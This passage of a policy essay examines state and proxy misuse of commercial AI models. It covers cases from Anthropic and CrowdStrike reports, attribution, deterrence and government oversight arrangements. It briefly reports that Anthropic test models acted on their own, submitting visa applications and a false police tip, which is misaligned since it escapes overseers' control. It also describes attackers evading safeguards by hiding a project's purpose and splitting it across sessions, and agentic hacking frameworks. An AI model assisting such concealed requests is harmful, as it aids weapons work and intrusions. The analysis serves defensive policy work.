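Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests. The cell's members got the rest through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work across sessions so that no single conversation revealed the whole project. This took some patience but no resources that only a state has. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

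Anthropic did not name the group. JNS's *Anthropic reveals Yemenis vibecoding ballistic missile guidance* and Zee News' *Inside the Anthropic report* both infer from the missile's planned range that it was probably the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen. That guess is reasonable, but it doesn't settle what kind of attacker this was. If Iranian money or parts reached the project, the cell was a state proxy. If the Houthis ran it on their own, it could be called a terrorist group's project, or even a state program, since they govern the territory. The engineers' skills and their use of Claude would be the same in every case.

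The "state-backed" label would still matter under Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, because the report's claim about model theft excludes attackers with state backing. The claim covers this cell if the Houthis were acting alone but not if Iran was helping them, even though Iranian help with rocket parts would not make anyone in the cell a better hacker.

### Freelancers who said the state was paying

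Anthropic's report describes another case that depends even more on a fact outsiders can't check. A small team in Russia used Claude Code to develop a swarm of exploding drones that could pick targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team trained its targeting software on combat footage from Ukraine and loaded code onto real circuit boards.

Anthropic judged that the team was a group of freelancers, not a Russian state entity. The team used eight of its nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. But it had ties to a regional university, and it claimed to have received money from Russia's Ministry of Defence and two state technology funds, which Anthropic could not verify. If the claim was true, the team was a state proxy. But the claim may have been a boast to impress customers, in which case the team was a private business.

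### Four hacking campaigns and no named sponsor

In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike described four attackers who had let AI agents choose and carry out the steps of a break-in between May and August. CrowdStrike could examine their attack software in detail because they had left it in folders that anyone could open, according to Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026). kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* reports that all four had got past the safeguards of commercial models. CrowdStrike identified them by language, location and skill, but not by sponsor.

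| Attacker | Main targets | Use of Claude | Clues about a sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Spanish and English speaker | At least 15 health care organizations in Argentina | One agent chose each step and another carried it out | Few; stolen medical records could interest criminals or spies |
| Probably a Chinese speaker | Government bodies in two countries, and companies in Brazil and the US | Two attack systems, reached through a Chinese proxy service | Government targets suggest espionage, but the companies included food, retail and travel firms |
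| A low-skilled attacker in Indonesia | Indonesian government domains and some companies | Over 800 ready-made "skills", mostly from public code | None; the attacker sometimes had to urge the model to keep trying |
| A Russian-speaking group | A US maker of customer-management software, firms in Russia, Kyrgyzstan and the US, and one government domain | One command started a seven-stage attack | Attacks on Russian firms fit poorly with Russian state sponsorship |

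A government target is weak evidence of a state attacker, since three of these four attackers, including the least skilled, broke into or attacked government systems. The attacker's language is not much better evidence, because Chinese and Russian speakers include criminals, contractors and students as well as spies.

The attackers' tools don't reveal the sponsor either. ARTEX is a free program that connects AI models to hacking tools and divides a break-in among several agents. In early October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) described an attacker who used it to steal data from South Korean financial institutions. CrowdStrike thought the attacker was probably one person in China, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*.

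Later that month, CrowdStrike connected ARTEX to Vapor Panda, an espionage group with links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organizations in 11 days, and that CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them. Google has also seen extortion gangs use ARTEX. The tool's developer withdrew the code because of the misuse, but copies are still circulating. Within a few weeks, investigators had found the same program being used by an attacker who was probably an individual, a state-linked group and ordinary criminals.

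Vapor Panda ran ARTEX mostly on the Chinese model DeepSeek, where American companies' classifiers and account bans have no effect.

Telling these attackers apart will probably get harder. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's warning that low-skilled hackers are likely to become much more dangerous over the next 12 months and could run campaigns on the scale of organized criminals or state-linked groups. CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence in its related judgment that AI agents are turning basic break-ins into a commodity.

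### Sponsor, or resources and skill?

A developer should define the attackers its safeguards should withstand by their resources and skill, because it can test against those. For example, it can hire five chemists, give them six months, a budget and twenty accounts, and measure how much the model helps them. To test against a "state-backed" attacker, it would first have to decide which of a state's resources the red team should have, and after that the "state-backed" label would add nothing to the test.

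An attacker's money and skill need to be rated separately. Aum had more money than the $10 million that RAND allows for an OC4 operation, the level of many leading state-sponsored groups, yet it sprayed Tokyo with a harmless strain of anthrax. The Yemen cell knew about missiles but needed a programmer. Rating either group on a single scale from novice to state would misrepresent what it could do with a model.

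Sponsorship still matters when it provides something a group could not get otherwise. A government can give its proxy genuine identity documents, salaries for years of work, or a jailbreak that nobody else knows. A developer can also list these resources when it defines which attackers its safeguards should stop. It could then decide that the safeguards should stop a team with ten specialists and a million dollars, but don't have to stop one that also has an unlimited supply of real passports.

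The scope sets how strong the safeguards must be for every customer, so a developer doesn't need to know an anonymous customer's budget or training, which are no easier to see than who is paying. A classifier that withstands a well-funded team of chemists will do so whether a cult or a government ministry funds them. The sponsor matters once the developer has caught someone and has to decide which government to warn and how urgently.

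RAND's OC3 category, which describes ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to $1 million, would be a reasonable starting point for defining scope by capability, though a developer would have to add scientific training to the criteria. The Russian drone team would be in scope whether or not the Ministry of Defence had paid it. An intelligence officer working alone from an ordinary account would also be in scope, but would be left out if scope were defined by sponsor.

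## Can security and intelligence agencies cover what developers leave out?

Some attackers will be too strong for a developer's safeguards, however the developer defines their scope. A developer that excludes state-backed attackers from that scope is relying on security and intelligence agencies to deal with them, whether or not it says so.

Mauroni gives the most direct argument for this division of labor. He thinks collecting intelligence on the people behind a weapons threat, and acting against them, is much easier than writing rules for the many AI data centers under construction. But he compares intelligence work with regulation and doesn't consider safeguards that companies build themselves. His argument also depends on agencies finding out about the threat. When a state misuses a commercial model, some of the best evidence is on the company's servers.

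### What agencies can do that a company can't

An intelligence agency can recruit a scientist in a foreign laboratory, intercept calls, or photograph a test site from space. Anthropic could only guess from data file labels that the bird flu researcher's group had samples of the virus, but an agency with a source in the laboratory could find out. Governments can also threaten retaliation, impose sanctions, prosecute hackers, and hold other states to treaties. A developer acting alone can do little to a foreign state beyond closing its accounts.

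Government agencies can act against a state contractor in ways that a company can't, but they may take years to do so. In August 2026, the US Justice Department seized the web domains of a hacking contractor that the FBI calls QTFY. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) reports that QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The US government connected these hackers to their state clients, which Anthropic could not do for the two students in Hunan. But QTFY had been active since May 2018, and had broken into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health in 2024.

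Agencies have also missed entire weapons programs. Hersman and Nelson argue that diplomacy can save lives, citing the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the 1970s Biological Weapons Convention, which banned developing biological ones. But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built up Biopreparat, a biological weapons program. Western governments learned how large it was only after one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. The convention still has no inspectors, unlike the later treaty on chemical weapons.

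### Why deterrence works better against attacks than against spying

A threat of retaliation should deter a state if

q × C > B

where *B* is what the state expects to gain, *C* is what retaliation would cost it, and *q* is the chance that the victim blames the right state and acts.

A biological attack that kills thousands of people could provoke a war. If the attacker would lose 100 times what it hoped to gain, its expected loss exceeds that gain whenever the chance of being blamed is above 1%. Agencies therefore don't need to be very good at attribution to deter a government that wants to survive. This reasoning assumes that leaders judge the odds sensibly, which a desperate government may not do.

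For espionage, *C* is small. Nearly every capable government spies, so few want to treat spying as an act of war, and the usual penalties are sanctions, expulsions and criminal charges against people who will never stand trial. If the harm from the penalty is half the value of the stolen data, even certain blame won't deter a state. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day on government networks in 2024 and 2.63 million a day in 2025, according to Lee. Most such attempts fail, but these figures are not evidence that anyone is deterring the attackers.

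Even for biological weapons, deterrence mainly discourages states from using them. A commercial model would help earlier, while scientists are planning experiments and developing an agent, and a state that keeps this work secret risks much less retaliation. The US intelligence assessment described earlier concludes that several states probably have active programs, so neither deterrence nor the treaty has stopped development. Deterrence can't prevent accidents either. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. A developer that relies on deterrence accepts that its model might help a state make a weapon, and hopes the state will neither use the weapon nor lose control of it.

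### Where attribution fails

The Soviet government blamed the Sverdlovsk deaths on contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about this for more than a decade. The American anthrax letters of 2001 were also hard to trace, although the attack took place in the United States and the spores came from an American strain. The FBI took nearly seven years to name its suspect. A National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from.

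Better tools would help. Junaid Nabi, the RAND scientist whom Mauroni quotes, says that spending on pandemics has crowded out forensic genomics (using an agent's genes to trace its source) and the monitoring of DNA orders. He adds that the government's $500 million genomic surveillance program can't detect AI-designed sequences that resemble no known organism. Mauroni disagrees with Nabi's proposal to consolidate biodefense under fewer agencies but doesn't dispute that these gaps exist.

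A state can also use a proxy. Investigators may learn which militia released an agent but not whether its sponsor knew, and few governments would start a war without knowing that. This lowers *q* in the formula for the sponsor, and *C* may be small for the proxy. Deterrence is therefore weakest against the attackers who might gain most from a commercial model.

AI is making cyberattacks harder to attribute too. In July 2026, an attacker used up to eight AI agents to map 21 Taiwanese government systems and steal more than 2,500 personnel records in four days. Lee reports that Dream, the Israeli company that described the attack, could not determine which model the agents used, and that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an intrusion without saying who was behind it. The attacker built the attack tool from two open-source frameworks, which anyone can download. If the agents ran on a commercial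 model, its developer may have records that would help identify the attacker, but there may be no such records if they ran on a downloaded model.

### What only the developer can see

Anthropic's September report shows how much a state-backed user may reveal to a chatbot. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find Chinese intermediaries who could supply German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields. The emails Claude drafted to suppliers hid the buyer's identity, but the manager also had Claude write briefings for a director, which described the plan as a way around European trade controls. Anthropic could see the plan behind what looked to each supplier like an ordinary request for a quote.

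But only a government could have stopped the shipment. Anthropic banned the account, watched for new ones, and used the findings to improve its safeguards. It says it shares intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", but in describing this case it doesn't mention telling an export control agency.

Users sometimes say who they work for. One person compiling files on Asian religious leaders told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state, which a foreign agency might have needed months to establish. The statement could still be a lie, as could the Russian drone team's claims about its funding.

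A developer can also connect accounts that look unrelated to outsiders. Anthropic linked 16 accounts to two Iranian surveillance units, and found that two Chinese security operations had used the same commercial VPN server. In its study of 832 banned accounts, Anthropic concluded that dangerous attackers now differ from others more in how they orchestrate AI than in their technical skill. Investigators who examine a victim's network afterwards see the attack's effects but little of this orchestration.

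The developer can also cut off access. An agency can ask a court to order a company to hand over records, but it first has to know that a suspect is using that company's model. The developer can ban a user the same day, without proving a crime. The ban may not last, though. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days.

From these cases, Anthropic argues that AI companies will keep gaining "threat-relevant visibility" that "even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack". It thinks early insight into research could give governments time for policy action or, in extreme cases, law enforcement. The claim is plausible for what users type into Claude, but outsiders can't fully test it because agencies don't publish what they know. An agency may have been watching the military institute in the chikungunya case for years. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the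 claim, since it makes the company look indispensable to national security.

Developers also don't see their competitors' traffic. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. A developer may misread what it does see. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that AI companies may be the first to notice a new capability, but that weapons and conflict experts have to judge when it creates a real security risk.

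Developers and agencies therefore can't simply divide attackers between them, with developers handling novices and agencies handling states. Each may hold part of the evidence about the same state program, and dealing with that program usually takes powers that only one of them has.

### Who has accepted the job?

As of late 2026, government bodies in several countries work with AI companies to address misuse. None has publicly accepted responsibility for stopping states from misusing commercial models, although a secret agreement could exist.

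| Arrangement | What the government side does | Responsibility for state misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguard testing by the UK and US AI institutes | Looks for weaknesses and tells the company | Not accepted; the company decides what to fix and when to release |
| Work with the US nuclear security agency | Supplies expertise on nuclear weapons | Not accepted; the company runs the safeguard |
| Threat reports from companies | Receives some findings | Not accepted; companies rarely say which authority received a report or what it did |
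| US executive order of June 2026 | Tests models' cyber abilities in secret | Unknown, because the testing framework is not public |
| White House notification rule of October 2026 | Demands that companies report and fix incidents | Not accepted; the duties fall on companies |
| US incident guidance of October 2026 | Advises companies and accepts voluntary reports | Outside the definition of an incident |

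The testing arrangement comes closest to addressing the problem. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both organizations tested several versions of the company's safeguards. Anthropic values their knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modeling, and says their feedback helps its systems withstand "some of the most sophisticated attempts at misuse". A government red team is probably the best available substitute for a hostile state's. But the team can only report how hard the safeguards were to break, and someone else has to deal with any state that breaks them.

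The US institute has also become weaker. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former government officials say its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The institute has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its safety research, and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence" instead of "AI", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

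CAISSI's recent work with the company Scale AI still concentrates on novices. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 chemistry questions whose answers have both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tested about 30 models, which were right about half the time and usually answered even when they recognized that a question was dual-use. The results are also relevant to experts, since a correct answer is useful to anyone who understands it, but the research lead said the aim was to study how much uplift "a novice" can get. A government body with access to weapons experts could have complemented the companies' tests by studying professionals, but this first benchmark covers much the same attacker as those tests.

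The nuclear work has produced a safeguard. In 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that maintains the US nuclear stockpile. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs in a form that Anthropic's engineers were allowed to see, and Anthropic used it to train the classifier to separate worrying conversations from ordinary ones about nuclear power or medicine. The classifier was 96% accurate in early tests. The agency contributed knowledge that the company could not legally have obtained otherwise, but Anthropic runs the classifier and decides what to do about the users it flags.

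The executive order of June 2026 covers only cyber capabilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies will measure models against a secret threshold. If a model meets it, participating developers give the model to the government for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as critical infrastructure companies, receive it. This could help defenders prepare for a state that later misuses the model. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finished its voluntary testing framework in August but didn't publish it, so outsiders can't check whether any agency has to monitor misuse after a model's release.

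*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that in October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told all AI companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair the harm. One of Anthropic's test models had submitted 20 visa applications to the State Department, and another case involved a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. The Force called notification "not optional" but named no penalties. Its statement is broad enough to cover a foreign spy who uses Claude to break into a network, but it doesn't mention state users, and the incidents behind it involved models acting by themselves.

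A week later, CAISSI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, they mainly concern AI agents that take significant actions without instruction. The definition excludes actions that the operator or "any adversarial source" told the agent to take. A company could therefore follow all ten practices without reporting that a state had directed its model in an attack, although laws on reporting cyber incidents might still apply.

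Anthropic (2026) proposes a different division of work in its June 2026 policy framework. Developers would test their most capable models, bring in outside evaluators, disclose risks and incidents, and answer to the government. Governments and other sectors would invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. These investments help against any attacker, including a state, but they don't settle who should act when a company finds a foreign weapons program among its customers.

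### The proposal for cleared teams

Hersman and Nelson want public-private partnerships that combine classified intelligence with data from AI companies and third parties. People with security clearances on both sides would look for threats together, because companies lack the intelligence needed to understand state and terrorist threats, while governments lack data on suspicious users and don't fully understand what the models can do. Hersman and Nelson suspect that lack of access to classified data is also part of the reason some companies have weakened their safety commitments.

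In the venom case, Anthropic had to rely on published compliance assessments to judge whether the location was suspicious. A cleared employee on such a team could have asked an agency whether it knew of weapons work at that institute. Even a one-word answer might have helped Anthropic decide whether to ban the account at once or watch it for longer.

Mauroni writes of these partnerships, "I don't think this will ever happen". He explains little beyond calling such ideas impractical in the near term for the current administration and the AI industry, but there are good reasons for doubt. Agencies guard their sources, many AI researchers are foreign citizens who can't easily get clearances, and customers abroad may leave a company that shares their conversations with American intelligence. The NNSA classifier shows that a limited partnership can work when an agency shares general warning signs.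 Hersman and Nelson's plan is much harder because it involves secrets about particular programs and private data about particular users.

More modestly, Herzog and colleagues propose a standing forum where developers and outside security experts would decide together which new capabilities need scrutiny or limits. More than 100 experts, including some from AI companies and governments, began working on this at a conference in April. The forum could meet without its members exchanging users' data or the names of suspected laboratories. It could improve capability thresholds, but would help little in investigating a suspicious account.

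A workable version of the larger plan would probably start with limited sharing. The company would send a cleared team only the cases that met an agreed standard of suspicion, and would withhold users' names until the agency had a legal basis to ask for them. The agency would say how concerned it was without revealing its sources. This would protect ordinary users better than open access to logs, but it would miss careful state users whose requests never looked suspicious.

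### When the developer and the user live under different governments

Relying on agencies makes the most sense when the developer, the victim and the agency are in the same country or in allied ones. The surveillance system in Mali does not meet that condition. Its builder had Claude remove a warrant check from the part that compiles files on phone users. The Malian agency that might have protected those users was the likely customer, and American agencies have no general duty to protect Malians from their own government.

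The same is true of the Iranians whom the two surveillance units tracked, and of the ten Chinese citizens whom a police academy student marked for "control" with Claude's help. If a developer leaves state users to security agencies, these people have almost no protection, because the agencies responsible for them are the attackers. The developer's refusals, monitoring and bans may be their only safeguards, though these are weak against a state.

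Victims in third countries, such as the North African authority whose identity records the suspected Russian group stole, depend on others to warn them. Anthropic can contact them directly, but an American agency that receives the same report may put its own interests first, for example by staying silent so it can keep watching the group.

The arrangement fails when the attacker's own government controls the developer. Lee writes that Chinese AI companies don't report misuse of their models. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, found that state-affiliated Chinese groups more than doubled their attacks after handing work to DeepSeek and other open-source models. Taiwan can't order DeepSeek to disclose its records, and Beijing has no reason to investigate its own hackers, so Taiwan's agencies can work only from the victims' side.

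### When the developer's own government is the user

American officials tend to think of hostile states when they discuss state misuse, but a foreign government could see American agencies' use of Claude as state misuse too. The US government can also harm its own citizens. In 2013, Edward Snowden revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, and a federal appeals court later ruled that the program had exceeded what Congress authorized. An AI model could make such collection far more intrusive by reading and summarizing more records than any staff could.

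In Shah and colleagues' paper, a use counts as misuse only if it goes against the developer's wishes, so a use that a contract permits isn't misuse, however harmful it is. Claude Gov can run without classifiers on classified networks, where only people with clearances can see what happens, so most of Anthropic's staff can't monitor those users. The company's main protection is the contract, which it would struggle to enforce because it can't observe breaches.

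Security agencies can't cover what developers leave out, because they may be the ones misusing the models. Companies now have to report incidents to the Super Intelligence Force. The director of national intelligence leads it, and a Pentagon undersecretary is one of its co-chairs. A company that caught an American intelligence agency misusing its model might have to report the case to that agency's superiors.

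The June order creates a similar conflict. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standards for powerful cyber models and decides which models meet them. The NSA also spies on foreign networks. If it is allowed to use what it learns during the early-access period, it could report the software flaws that a new model finds or keep some for its own operations. The government has a formal process for weighing this choice, but it is largely secret.

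The Federation suggests that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models independently. This would help catch technical errors but would do less about government misuse, because the centers work under Defense Department contracts and the agencies would still make the final decision.

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department, so it could in principle provide a civilian check. Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that closer ties to the White House could lead officials to alter or mute its findings, while others hope those ties will bring it more money and influence. Neither outcome would give it authority over an intelligence agency. Courts and congressional committees have that authority, but they usually learn about secret programs late, and they would need technical help to understand what a model had done. A developer could help them by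 insisting that its government contracts require tamper-proof logs that cleared inspectors could read, even if the company's own staff could not.
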